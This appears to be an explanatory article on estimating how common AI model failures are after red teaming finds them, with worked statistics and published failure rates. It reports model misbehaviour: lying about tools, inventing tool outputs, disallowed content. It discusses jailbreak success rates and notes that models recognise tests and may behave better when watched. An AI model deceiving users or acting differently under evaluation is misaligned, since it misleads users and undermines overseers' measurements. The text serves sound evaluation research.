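# Estimating how common a model failure is after finding it by search

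## What does it mean to say how common a model failure is?

A model failure is an output of an AI model that meets a written description of unwanted behaviour. For example, a chatbot might invent a court ruling, give working instructions for a poison, or tell its user that it has finished a job it never began. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models, which take in a text, called the prompt, and generate a reply. The companies that build these models and outside researchers look for failures before and after release. Much of this work is red teaming, in which people or other models write prompts meant to make the model fail.

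After testers find a failure, knowing how common it is helps a company decide whether to release the model, what to fix first and how closely to monitor the model afterwards. Epidemiologists measure how common a disease is by its prevalence, which HealthKnowledge, a public health training site, defines as the proportion of a defined population that has the disease at one point in time or over a stated period. For example, if 1,000 of a town's 10,000 women have high blood pressure on 1 January 2006, the prevalence among them that day is 10%. The prevalence of a model failure is the proportion of a defined set of uses in which the failure occurs.

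### The parts of a rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, estimates that the company's automated grader would find a breach of the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns of real use. A turn here is one reply from the model, and a grader is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A reader needs four details to know what the 8.6 refers to, and the card gives all of them: a case definition (the harassment policy), a unit of count (the turn), a target population (ChatGPT conversations, with some exclusions) and a model version with a date.

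Nobody can count cases without first defining a case. In CDC's *Lesson 1*, part of an introductory course from the main US public health agency, the epidemiologist decides what a case is, counts the cases, and then divides by the size of the population. For example, investigators of a listeriosis outbreak in North Carolina counted only people who lived in Winston-Salem, fell ill between 24 October 2000 and 4 January 2001, and had both a compatible illness and *Listeria* in a normally sterile part of the body. A looser definition catches more true cases but also more false ones. The definition of a suspected case of rubella covers any sudden, widespread rash, so it also includes measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. A model failure such as "harassment" can likewise be defined strictly or loosely. An insult that a user requested for a novel's villain counts under some definitions but not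 others.

Definitions and graders also change over time, which makes rates measured at different times hard to compare. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* put harassment by the earlier model GPT-5.4 at 63.4 per 100,000 turns. It is hard to tell how much of the apparent sevenfold improvement from 63.4 to 8.6 is real, because OpenAI had changed its measurement pipeline so much by the time of GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

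Williams and colleagues define their target population unusually precisely. They drew on ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with a file attached, so their rates apply to the use that remains. The rates also depend on when they were measured. The team measured GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after its release and found it lying about its tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 turns, compared with 65.0 for GPT-5.2. But rates also changed while a single model was in service, and for the typical category they changed more than they did between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the running system may explain part of this.

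### Turns, conversations, users and tasks

Suppose that in one week 4,000 people hold 20,000 conversations with a chatbot, which replies 100,000 times. Twenty of the replies are failures, and they occur in 12 conversations held by 8 people.

| Unit of count | Units with a failure | All units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Conversation | 12 | 20,000 | 0.06% |
| User | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

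The same twenty events give a rate per user ten times the rate per turn. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the failures are spread across users. If all twenty had occurred in one conversation, the rate per user would be 0.025%; if each had affected a different user, it would be 0.5%. Over a longer period, such as a month, the rate per user rises even if the rate per turn stays the same, because each user has more chances to encounter the failure.

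In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are rates of distress among users, not of model failures, but the rate of a model failure can differ in the same way depending on whether one counts users or messages.

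Counting failures in a unit smaller than the turn can reverse a ranking of models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of factual errors in real use, shows that 12.7% of individual claims were wrong for the model o3, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. But o3 had a higher share of responses with at least one major false claim, at 22.0% against 20.6%, probably partly because it made more claims in each response. The unit can also change within one document. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for that model, the standard tests cover only the final reply of a conversation, while the tests using simulated mental-health conversations cover every reply.

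A task is a larger unit than a turn. A model working as an agent, for example on a piece of software, may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If each step had an independent 0.02% chance of failure, about 9.5% of 500-step tasks would contain at least one failure.

Red teamers face the same problem with the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. One scored 89% and the other 31%. But for the higher-scoring jailbreak, a request effectively counted as a success if any of 392 sampled replies complied, while the other jailbreak got only one reply per request. A request that works once in a hundred tries has a $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%, chance of working at least once in 392 tries.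 The two scores therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not establish which jailbreak is better.

### Two sources of randomness

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model usually refuses can still produce a failure once in a hundred runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. One can estimate it by running the prompt many times and calculating the share of outputs that meet the case definition. They found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, including prompts that the model refuses on most runs.

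Chance also decides which prompt arrives. Write $p(x)$ for the elicitation probability of a prompt $x$ (together with the conversation before it) and $D$ for the target population. Prevalence is then the average elicitation probability over the target population:

$$\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

A failure's frequency is the probability that the model fails when it answers once in a randomly chosen use. This is the expected share of failures, but over millions of turns the actual share will be close to it.

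Very different models can have the same average failure rate. One model might have a concentrated failure, which occurs every time on 20 of every 100,000 prompts and never on the rest. Another might have a diffuse failure, which has a 1 in 5,000 chance of occurring each time any prompt is run. Prevalence is 0.02% in both cases, but a tester who reran a failing prompt would see the concentrated failure every time and would probably never see the diffuse one again.

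Jones and colleagues define three further quantities, two of which differ between these models. Worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among a set of prompts, is 100% for the concentrated failure once the set is large enough to include one of the bad prompts, and 0.02% for the diffuse one. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is 0.02% for the concentrated failure and zero for the diffuse one. Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of a number of prompts once, is about 86% for both over 10,000 randomly drawn turns, even though the chance of failure on any one of those turns is only 0.02%.

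The two sources of randomness also limit what repetition can teach. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test result into the part that comes from the choice of questions and the part that comes from the model's varying answers to a fixed question. For a failure that either happens or does not, the split is

$$\pi(1-\pi) = \mathrm{Var}_{x}[\,p(x)\,] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,]$$

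The variance for the concentrated failure comes entirely from the first term on the right, and the variance for the diffuse one comes entirely from the second. Rerunning the same prompts and averaging the results shrinks only the second term. A team that ran 200 prompts a thousand times each would know those 200 elicitation probabilities almost exactly but would have learned nothing about the other prompts users send.

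*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) holds a single prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's own randomness leads to a rare output, for events as rare as one in a billion. Estimating prevalence would still require averaging this probability over the prompts the model receives.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars have separate names for two jobs that red teaming tends to run together. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a system that must keep to some safety property $\psi$ while its surroundings disturb it. The property might be that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances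 and $f(x)$ the course of events that follows. Falsification is the search for a single counterexample:

$$\text{find } x \ \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

Failure-probability estimation asks for

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\,]$$

where the average runs over disturbances in proportion to how likely they are in the real environment. That likelihood plays no part in falsification. A gust of wind that comes once in a century serves as a counterexample just as well as one that comes every week. Corso and colleagues also describe a task between the two, the search for the most likely failure, which does use the likelihoods but returns one event and no total. A search may not even give a fair idea of the variety of failures. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*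 (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the other possibilities unexplored.

Researchers on language models make the same distinction. Yang and colleagues point out that an input that elicits a failure does not by itself establish how often the failure occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which is valuable for finding problems nobody had thought of but does not attempt measurement. Searching is the sensible way to discover a rare failure, because a random sample of 200 turns would miss one with a prevalence of 0.02% about 96 times in 100, and nobody can write a case definition for a failure that nobody has seen. The problem arises when testers compute a rate from the search results.

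### A failure at 0.02% and a report of 30%

Take the chatbot with 20 failures in every 100,000 turns. A tester comes upon one of them, the index case, and the team writes down a rule for what counts as the same failure. They then compose 200 prompts similar to the one that set it off, run each once, and count 60 failures. Their report says that the model fails 30% of the time. The inflation factor, meaning the rate on the searched or selected cases divided by the prevalence, is

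$$\frac{60/200}{20/100{,}000} = \frac{0.30}{0.0002} = 1{,}500$$

The 30% is a sound estimate of the average elicitation probability over failure-selected prompts, which the team chose because they, or prompts like them, had made the model fail. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 37%. The interval accounts for chance variation within this kind of prompt, but not for how these prompts differ from the ones users send. A larger batch from the same team would therefore narrow the interval around roughly the same number, which would still be the wrong estimate of how often users see the failure.

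The 30% is a useful measure of how the model behaves on such prompts. It shows that the failure was not a fluke of a single run, and that a user who writes this way should expect it nearly a third of the time. The developer can also use it to test a fix. OpenAI tests its models in a similar way, on difficult conversations taken from real use, and notes that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic". *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, reports results on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. These figures compare the two models on hard prompts and don't measure how often either model makes errors in ordinary use.

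To get from 30% to a prevalence, the team would need to know how often prompts of this kind arrive. Suppose the failure occurs only on such prompts and the 200 in the test set represent them fairly. Then prompts of this kind must make up $0.0002 / 0.30$ of all traffic, or one turn in 1,500. The team can't get that share from the test set, because the testers decided how many such prompts to write.

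## Why does counting after a search give the wrong rate?

The team that reported 30% for a failure with a prevalence of 0.02% counted correctly, but its 200 prompts were unlike the ones users send. This error is called population mismatch, and measuring again doesn't remove it. If the team reran the same 200 prompts, it would get about 30% again. A search can also inflate a rate by chance. Testers follow up prompts that have just failed, and some of those failed only because the model happened to produce a bad response that time. When testers rerun the prompts they followed up, the rate falls, and the part that disappears is called chance inflation.

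More data from the same source reduces chance inflation, often quickly, but does not reduce population mismatch. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a similar distinction from measurement theory between reliability (how much a result varies from sample to sample) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure), and their concern about attack success rates is mainly about validity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists a large enough sample and a match between test prompts and real use as separate requirements.

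### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from ordinary use, stops at the first failure, on trial $N$, and reports a rate of $1/N$. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the average report is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{-p \ln p}{1-p}$$

For a failure with a true rate of 1%, this comes to 4.65%.

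The average wait is exactly right, at 100 trials. The error comes from turning each wait into a rate. A short wait gives a very high rate, and a long wait can't offset it because a rate can't fall below zero. About one tester in ten meets a failure within the first ten trials and reports 10% or more, and those testers account for three-fifths of the 4.65% average. The typical tester is not far off, since the median wait of 69 trials gives a rate of 1.4%. But the testers who find a failure quickly are probably the most likely to publish.

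The inflation factor here is roughly $\ln(1/p)$, so it grows slowly as failures get rarer. It is 2.6 for a true rate of 10% and 8.5 for 0.02%. Stopping early can't by itself explain a hundredfold error.

The remedy is older than computers. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was thinking about blood cells. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), Haldane pointed out that a count of 1,000 cells might put a common type at 20% give or take 1.3 points, which is needlessly precise for many purposes, and a rare type at 1% give or take 0.31, which is too vague to rule out 2%. The precision depends on how many of the rare cells turn up, so it makes sense to keep counting until a set number have. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, then proved which estimate to use. A tester who stops at the $k$-th failure, on trial $n$, should report

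$$\hat{p} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

The last trial had to be a failure, because the tester stopped there, and the formula leaves it out. That this removes the bias exactly takes one line to show:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k-1}{N-1}\right] = \sum_{n=k}^{\infty} \frac{k-1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k-1}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} = p\sum_{n=k}^{\infty}\binom{n-2}{k-2}p^{k-1}(1-p)^{n-k} = p$$

The last sum equals 1 because it adds up the probabilities of every possible wait for $k-1$ failures.

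Haldane's formula needs at least two failures, because with one it always gives zero. The plain ratio $k/n$ improves as $k$ grows but stays too high. For a true rate of 1%, it averages 1.93% if the tester stops at the second failure and 1.11% if the tester stops at the tenth. *Asymptotically optimum estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo, 2010) shows that for $k$ of three or more, the mean square error of Haldane's estimate, relative to $p^2$, is always below $1/(k-2)$. Ten failures therefore give a typical error of at most 35% of the true rate, and getting down to 10% takes about 100 failures. At a prevalence of 0.02%, the tester should expect to read 50,000 turns to find even ten failures. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) covers methods for putting confidence intervals around such estimates.

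Haldane's proof assumes that every trial has the same chance $p$ of producing a failure. If a red teamer learns from each refusal and writes a better prompt next time, that chance changes between trials, so there is no single $p$ to estimate. The formula also corrects only the inflation due to chance, so if the prompts come from the tester's imagination, it gives an unbiased failure rate for imagined prompts.

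Counting the index case is a version of the same mistake. Suppose a team finds a failure in its logs, adds 999 turns drawn at random, and reports the rate over all 1,000. If the prevalence is 0.02%, the random turns contribute 0.2 failures on average and the index case contributes one, so the expected reported rate is 0.12%, six times the true rate. The inflation is smaller when the failure is common or the sample is large. If the true failure rate is 5%, the expected reported rate is 9.75% in a set of 20 prompts that includes the index case, and 5.5% in a set of 200. The team can avoid this inflation by leaving the index case out of both the numerator and the denominator.

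### Keeping the worst performers

Take 1,000 prompts that each make the model fail 5% of the time. A team runs each one ten times and keeps those with three or more failures. The chance that any given prompt qualifies is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{10}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,10-j} \approx 0.0115$$

so about 12 prompts survive. They average 3.1 failures in ten runs, which looks like a failure rate of 31%. But all 1,000 prompts have an elicitation probability of 5%, including these 12. If the team runs the 12 another ten times each, it should expect about 6 failures in 120 runs, where the first round gave 37.

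Things picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A looser search criterion also lets in more prompts that the model usually answers correctly. For example, if a search keeps every question that a model gets wrong at least once in four attempts, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time still has a 34% chance of being kept (Schröder, 2026, *The Frontier Must Grow*).

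Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran into this effect while building *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard exam for AI models. They kept a question only if leading models failed on it, and about 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went on to human reviewers. This filter made the initial failure rate on the kept questions close to 100%. When models later took the finished exam, they got some of the questions right, which Phan and colleagues attribute to randomness in the models' answers. Phan and colleagues also warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

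Running each prompt more times helps separate prompts that fail often from those that happened to fail by chance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which compares 3 runs per prompt with 100, reports that estimates of a prompt's failure probability settle after roughly 20 to 50 runs. That seems right for failure probabilities of several percent, but not for lower ones. A prompt with a 1% failure probability has about a 60% chance of producing no failures in 50 runs.

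Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured how strong regression to the mean was by reanalysing results from SkillsBench. This benchmark runs AI coding agents on tasks with and without "skills", folders of instructions that the agent can load when it needs them. Each pairing of an agent setup with a task had at most three runs with skills and three without. In 169 of the 1,421 pairings, the agent did worse with the skills. Other researchers had begun to use gains and losses like these to decide which skills to drop.

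Zhang and Long took the 1,202 pairings with enough runs and set aside one run with skills and one without from each. They used the remaining runs to select pairings that showed a loss, then measured the loss for those pairings on the runs set aside, averaging the results over 2,000 random splits. The selected pairings lost 56.2 percentage points on the runs used to select them, but 9.9 on the runs set aside (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). For pairings selected because the agent had scored well without skills, the average loss fell from 16.1 points to 0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

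The held-out runs support the conclusion that the chosen pairings caused a loss on average, but a far smaller one than in the deciding runs. Zhang and Long warn against dividing 9.9 by 56.2 to conclude that 18% of the harm was real. The pairings have different true effects, each held-out comparison uses one run per side, and the data can't separate harm done by the skills from other disturbances between runs.

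Zhang and Long also tested a rule that switched skills off wherever the agent already scored well without them. The rule appeared to gain 2.9 points when they replayed it on the original data. They then shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" so that skills could have no effect, and the rule appeared to gain 4.5 points. On held-out runs it gained 0.1 points, with an uncertainty of most of a point. Shuffling is an easy test that other teams could use, because any gain that appears in shuffled data must come from the selection.

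Chance inflation is larger when each choice is based on less data. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied leaderboards, where the top model is first partly through good luck and the bottom one last partly through bad luck. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with 500 tasks, they estimate that luck adds 0.9 percentage points to the leading score, far less than the 46 points that disappeared in SkillsBench. In their model, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it. Noise also seems to explain the size of the effect fairly well. In experiments described in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the researchers picked the best on between 8 and 256 test items and scored it again on held-out items. Across nine settings, the advantage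 shrank by about as much as a simple model of noise predicted.

### Finding the regions that fail most

If a team ran every prompt thousands of times, chance would barely inflate the measured failure rate, but the team would still tend to study prompts that don't represent the ones it wants a rate for.

Divide ordinary use into regions, meaning groups of similar prompts, such as requests for legal citations or questions about drug doses. Region $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all turns and has a failure rate $p_i$. A team picks one failure at random from its logs and investigates the region it came from. Its chance of landing in region $i$ is proportional to $w_i p_i$, the share of turns that are failures in that region, so the expected failure rate of the region it investigates is

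$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i \cdot p_i}{\sum_i w_i p_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

The same thing happens with class sizes. If a school has one class of 10 pupils and one of 90, the average class size is 50. But if you average over pupils, counting the size of each pupil's class, you get 82, because 90 of the 100 pupils are in the big class.

Now suppose that all regions get equal use, that 99% of them fail at a rate of 0.01%, and that the other 1% fail at a rate of 20%. The prevalence is

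$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.20 \approx 0.0021$$

or 0.21%. The bad regions produce 95% of all failures, so that is almost always where the team ends up, and the expected rate in the region it finds is 19%. This is about 91 times the prevalence. The team could run a million prompts from the region and measure its rate perfectly, and the 19% would stand.

Dividing the expected rate by the prevalence gives the inflation factor in general:

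$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]^2} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]^2}$$

The inflation factor depends only on how unevenly the failure is spread across inputs. It is 1 for a diffuse failure and one over the prevalence for a fully concentrated one, or 5,000 at a prevalence of 0.02%. Uneven spread can easily produce factors in the hundreds or thousands, which stopping early could never do.

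A region can be as small as a single prompt. In that case, $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$ is the chance that a prompt that failed once in ordinary use will fail again when rerun. Developers often try to reproduce a reported failure, but one that is easy to reproduce may still be rare, because the reproduction rate depends on how concentrated the failure is. The prevalence can't be higher than the reproduction rate, but it can be much lower.

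Chouldechova and colleagues estimated how often each of 100 harmful prompts got a model to comply at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. As the temperature rose, the average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. At a temperature of zero, a prompt should either always work or never work, so any prompt that worked once will work again. At higher temperatures, the same average can come from many prompts that each work occasionally, and a tester who reran a successful one would often see it fail.

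How much failure rates vary between questions has to be measured. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports results for 34 models on a set of clinical questions called RadSaFE-200. Without reliable reference text to work from, the models made high-risk errors 12.0% of the time on average. Several questions had high-risk error rates above 60% even when averaged over six ways of deploying the models, and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error on the worst one. Someone who started from that question and wrote similar ones could easily get a failure rate several times the average. The 12.0% average also comes from a test set, whose mix of questions may differ from what doctors ask.

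The formula assumes that teams find regions in proportion to the failures they contain, as they would by following up a random complaint. Many searches favour the worst regions even more, because a tester or program returns to whatever worked last time. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search tool of this general kind and reports high error rates on the questions the tool generated, for both commercial and open models. It takes these rates as a sign that the failures reflect "intrinsic model weaknesses". The individual failures may well be real weaknesses, but the error rates depend on the search as well as the model. Kaur argues that testers who change how they elicit or score failures will change the harm rate even if the model stays the same.

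### Both errors in one set of prompts

Most searches produce both errors together. In another version of the 1,000-prompt example, 20 prompts are truly bad, with an elicitation probability of 40%, and the other 980 stay at 5%. The team again runs each prompt ten times and keeps those with three or more failures. This leaves about 28 prompts, of which 17 are truly bad and 11 reached three failures by chance.

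| What the team measures | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The 28 kept prompts, on the runs used to choose them | 39.1% |
| The 28 kept prompts, on new runs | 25.9% |
| All 1,000 prompts | 5.7% |

Chance inflation accounts for the drop from 39.1% to 25.9%, a factor of 1.5. Population mismatch accounts for the drop from 25.9% to 5.7%, a factor of 4.5. Multiplied together, they give an inflation factor of 6.9. A team that reran its prompts and reported 25.9% might reasonably think it had finished, but it would have removed only the smaller error. Even the 5.7% would be off if the 1,000 prompts were not a random sample of ordinary use.

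The same thing happened in SkillsBench. Zhang and Long chose pairings in which skills appeared to lower the score, and those pairings still lost 9.9 points on held-out runs. Across all 1,421 pairings, however, skills raised the average score by 18.7 points. The held-out runs gave a fair estimate of the effect in the chosen pairings, but that estimate has the wrong sign for the benchmark as a whole.

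### Stretching the case definition

Once a team has an index case and a batch of new replies, it has to decide which replies count as failures. Suppose the index case is an invented court ruling. Among 200 new replies, 10 invent a ruling and another 25 cite a real ruling but misstate what the court decided. The failure rate is 5% under the original rule, which counts only invented rulings, and 17.5% if the team also counts the misstatements.

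Widening the rule may be the right decision, since a misstated ruling can harm a user just as much as an invented one. But it is then wrong to keep calling the 17.5% the rate of invented rulings. Kaur notes that a judge that flags borderline outputs raises the measured rate, and that this can be useful because it can make a rare category of harm common enough to measure with a test of practical size.

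New runs would reproduce the 17.5%, so this error belongs with population mismatch, although here the trouble is that the counted cases do not match the failure in the headline. There can be some chance inflation too. A team that draws the line after reading the replies can draw it, without meaning to, just where it takes in a cluster that happened to turn up in this batch. Fixing the rule first and then grading new replies gets rid of that part. (Graders also make mistakes under a fixed rule, and for rare failures their false positives can swamp the true ones.)

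### Errors that make the rate too low

Selection can also push a rate down if the case definition sticks too closely to the first example. If the invented ruling came up in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, the team might define the failure as inventing rulings in housing cases. If one invented ruling in 20 concerns housing, this definition catches only one of the 20 failures in every 100,000 turns. The team then reports a prevalence of 0.001%, while the prevalence of the broader failure is 0.02%. Re-measuring with the same definition gives the same low figure, so this is also a mismatch.

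Luck can hide failures as well as exaggerate them. When all 1,000 prompts had a failure rate of 5%, about 600 got through their ten runs without failing. A team that classified those 600 as safe would be making the same mistake as the team that kept the worst 12. Stopping a test early can also hide failures. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a way to end tests once the estimate is precise enough, but warns that such a test may finish before a rare success on a hard task has appeared. The same applies to rare failures. To require stronger evidence when successes are scarce, the paper proposes multiplying the width of the uncertainty interval, by default fivefold, before deciding whether to stop.

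Collections of prompts chosen because a model failed on them also go out of date, because developers train later models to handle them. Suppose half of all failures in ordinary use come from prompts like those in the collection, and training cuts the failure rate on such prompts from 30% to 1% without affecting the other half. The failure rate on the collection falls thirtyfold, but the prevalence only falls from 20 to about 10 per 100,000 turns. Kaur separately requires that good results on a safety test reflect a general property of the model, and not just that it has learned to pass.

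A later model can look better on an earlier model's failures even if nobody trained it on them. Schröder built an exam from 889 short programs whose output a small model, Qwen3-4B, had failed to predict in four attempts. After one round of training on other programs, four retrained versions got between 92 and 131 right, compared with 12 for the original. On a new exam of 2,340 programs that were not selected by the original's mistakes, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. The first round's gain on the original exam therefore came largely from how that exam was built. Two further rounds brought real improvements of 5.0 and 2.9 points on the new exam.

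Rerunning the original model would not have exposed the problem, because it gave identical results each time. The problem came from which programs that model happened to get wrong, and only a new set of programs could remove it. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on prompts that users had flagged for factual errors may be partly affected in the same way, depending on which model wrote the flagged replies.

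## How large is the error when it is checked against real use?

Measuring an inflation factor for a deployed model requires two failure rates, one on selected prompts and one on a random sample of ordinary use. Outside researchers can rarely get the second, because companies keep users' conversations private. But Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published both rates for nine kinds of disallowed content and four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

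They mainly wanted to test a way of forecasting, before release, how often a new model will fail. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or graphic violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4, and had a GPT-5 model grade the last reply in each.

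### Prompts that had made a model fail

OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a test made up of prompts from real use that had previously made a model misbehave. OpenAI uses the results when it decides whether to launch a model. The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rate on these failure-selected prompts with its failure rate in real use.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns of real use | Inflation factor |
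|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Williams and colleagues published the rates but not the inflation factors, which are one column divided by the other. The factors are approximate, partly because the graders may differ between the columns. Still, a grader twice as strict in one column would only double or halve a factor.

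Chance probably explains little of the gap. OpenAI chose prompts whose earlier replies contained failures, and GPT-5.4 then wrote new replies, so most of the inflation from chance should already be gone. The sample of real use is also large. If the rate for violence is based on all 700,000 conversations, it represents about 96 failures, with a standard error of about 10%. That leaves population mismatch, which inflated the rate by a factor of 61 to 1,230 in seven of the nine categories.

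The selected prompts were also misleading about which failures matter most. GPT-5.4 failed on violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content on Challenging Prompts, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence. Users were also getting about 114 disallowed replies about non-violent wrongdoing in every million turns, even though the failure rate for that category on the selected prompts was 0.0%.

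### Why no single correction factor works

If OpenAI had divided all nine rates on Challenging Prompts by 276, the median of the seven factors above zero, it would have estimated 24 failures per 100,000 turns for sexual content and 61 for violence. The true figures were 110 and 14. The two rates of zero would have stayed at zero.

Giving each category its own factor doesn't solve the problem either, because the factors change from model to model. These are the factors for five of the categories, again calculated from the published rates:

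| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 753 | 418 | 339 | 331 |
| Hate | 1,030 | 418 | 118 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 78 | 125 | 44 | 61 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 51 | 208 | 84 | 182 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 368 | 691 | 583 | 0 |

Applying the factor worked out for hate on GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 would have given an estimate of 5.6 failures per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 39.0.

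A little algebra shows why the factor moves. Let $w$ be the share of ordinary turns that resemble the collected prompts, $s$ the failure rate on those turns, and $r$ the failure rate on all the others. Then the prevalence is $\pi = ws + (1-w)r$, and the inflation factor is

$$\frac{s}{\pi} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)\,r/s}$$

The share $w$ differs between categories and drifts as people use the model in new ways. The ratio $r/s$ changes whenever training affects the collected kind of prompt more than the rest. For example, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the failure rate for hate fell almost eightfold on Challenging Prompts, from 15.9% to 2.1%, but only halved in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing on GPT-5.4, $s$ was zero or close to it, so nearly all the failures came from prompts unlike those in the collection.

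Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible correction as a baseline for their own method. For each category, they took the failure rate on Challenging Prompts, $x$, and the rate in real use, $q$, for the three earlier models, and fitted

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

They then put GPT-5.4's rate on Challenging Prompts into the fitted equation to forecast its rate in real use. Most of the forecasts were reasonable. The equation gave 12.1 per 100,000 for violence (actual 13.7), 47.6 for harassment (actual 63.4) and 53.9 for sexual content (actual 110.2). The forecasts were far too low in the two categories where GPT-5.4's rate on Challenging Prompts was zero: 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing (actual 11.4) and 0.1 for extremism (actual 4.6).

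Most of the error in forecasts from failure-selected prompts has gone, but this may be mostly because the fit also uses earlier rates in real use. A constant correction factor corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Refitting the equation to the published rates gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.16 for hate, so the forecast barely depends on the test result and stays close to the earlier models' average rate in real use. For violent wrongdoing $\alpha$ is about −0.6 and for sexual content about −1.0, so a worse test result leads to a lower forecast. Non-violent wrongdoing has the $\alpha$ closest to 1, at about 0.8, but its forecast was 16 times too low. The fit also estimates two numbers from only three data points, and the correction requires having already measured several models in real use.

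### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues propose a forecasting method, deployment simulation, that avoids selecting for failures. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and has the new model write the next reply. A grader then labels the new replies, and the share that fail is the forecast. The new model answers only once per conversation, because early experiments with longer simulations brought no clear improvement.

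Using real conversations also avoids a problem that affects many tests written by researchers, which is that models can often recognise them. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and then the test understates its failure rate. (Challenging Prompts come from real use, so this problem should largely spare them.)

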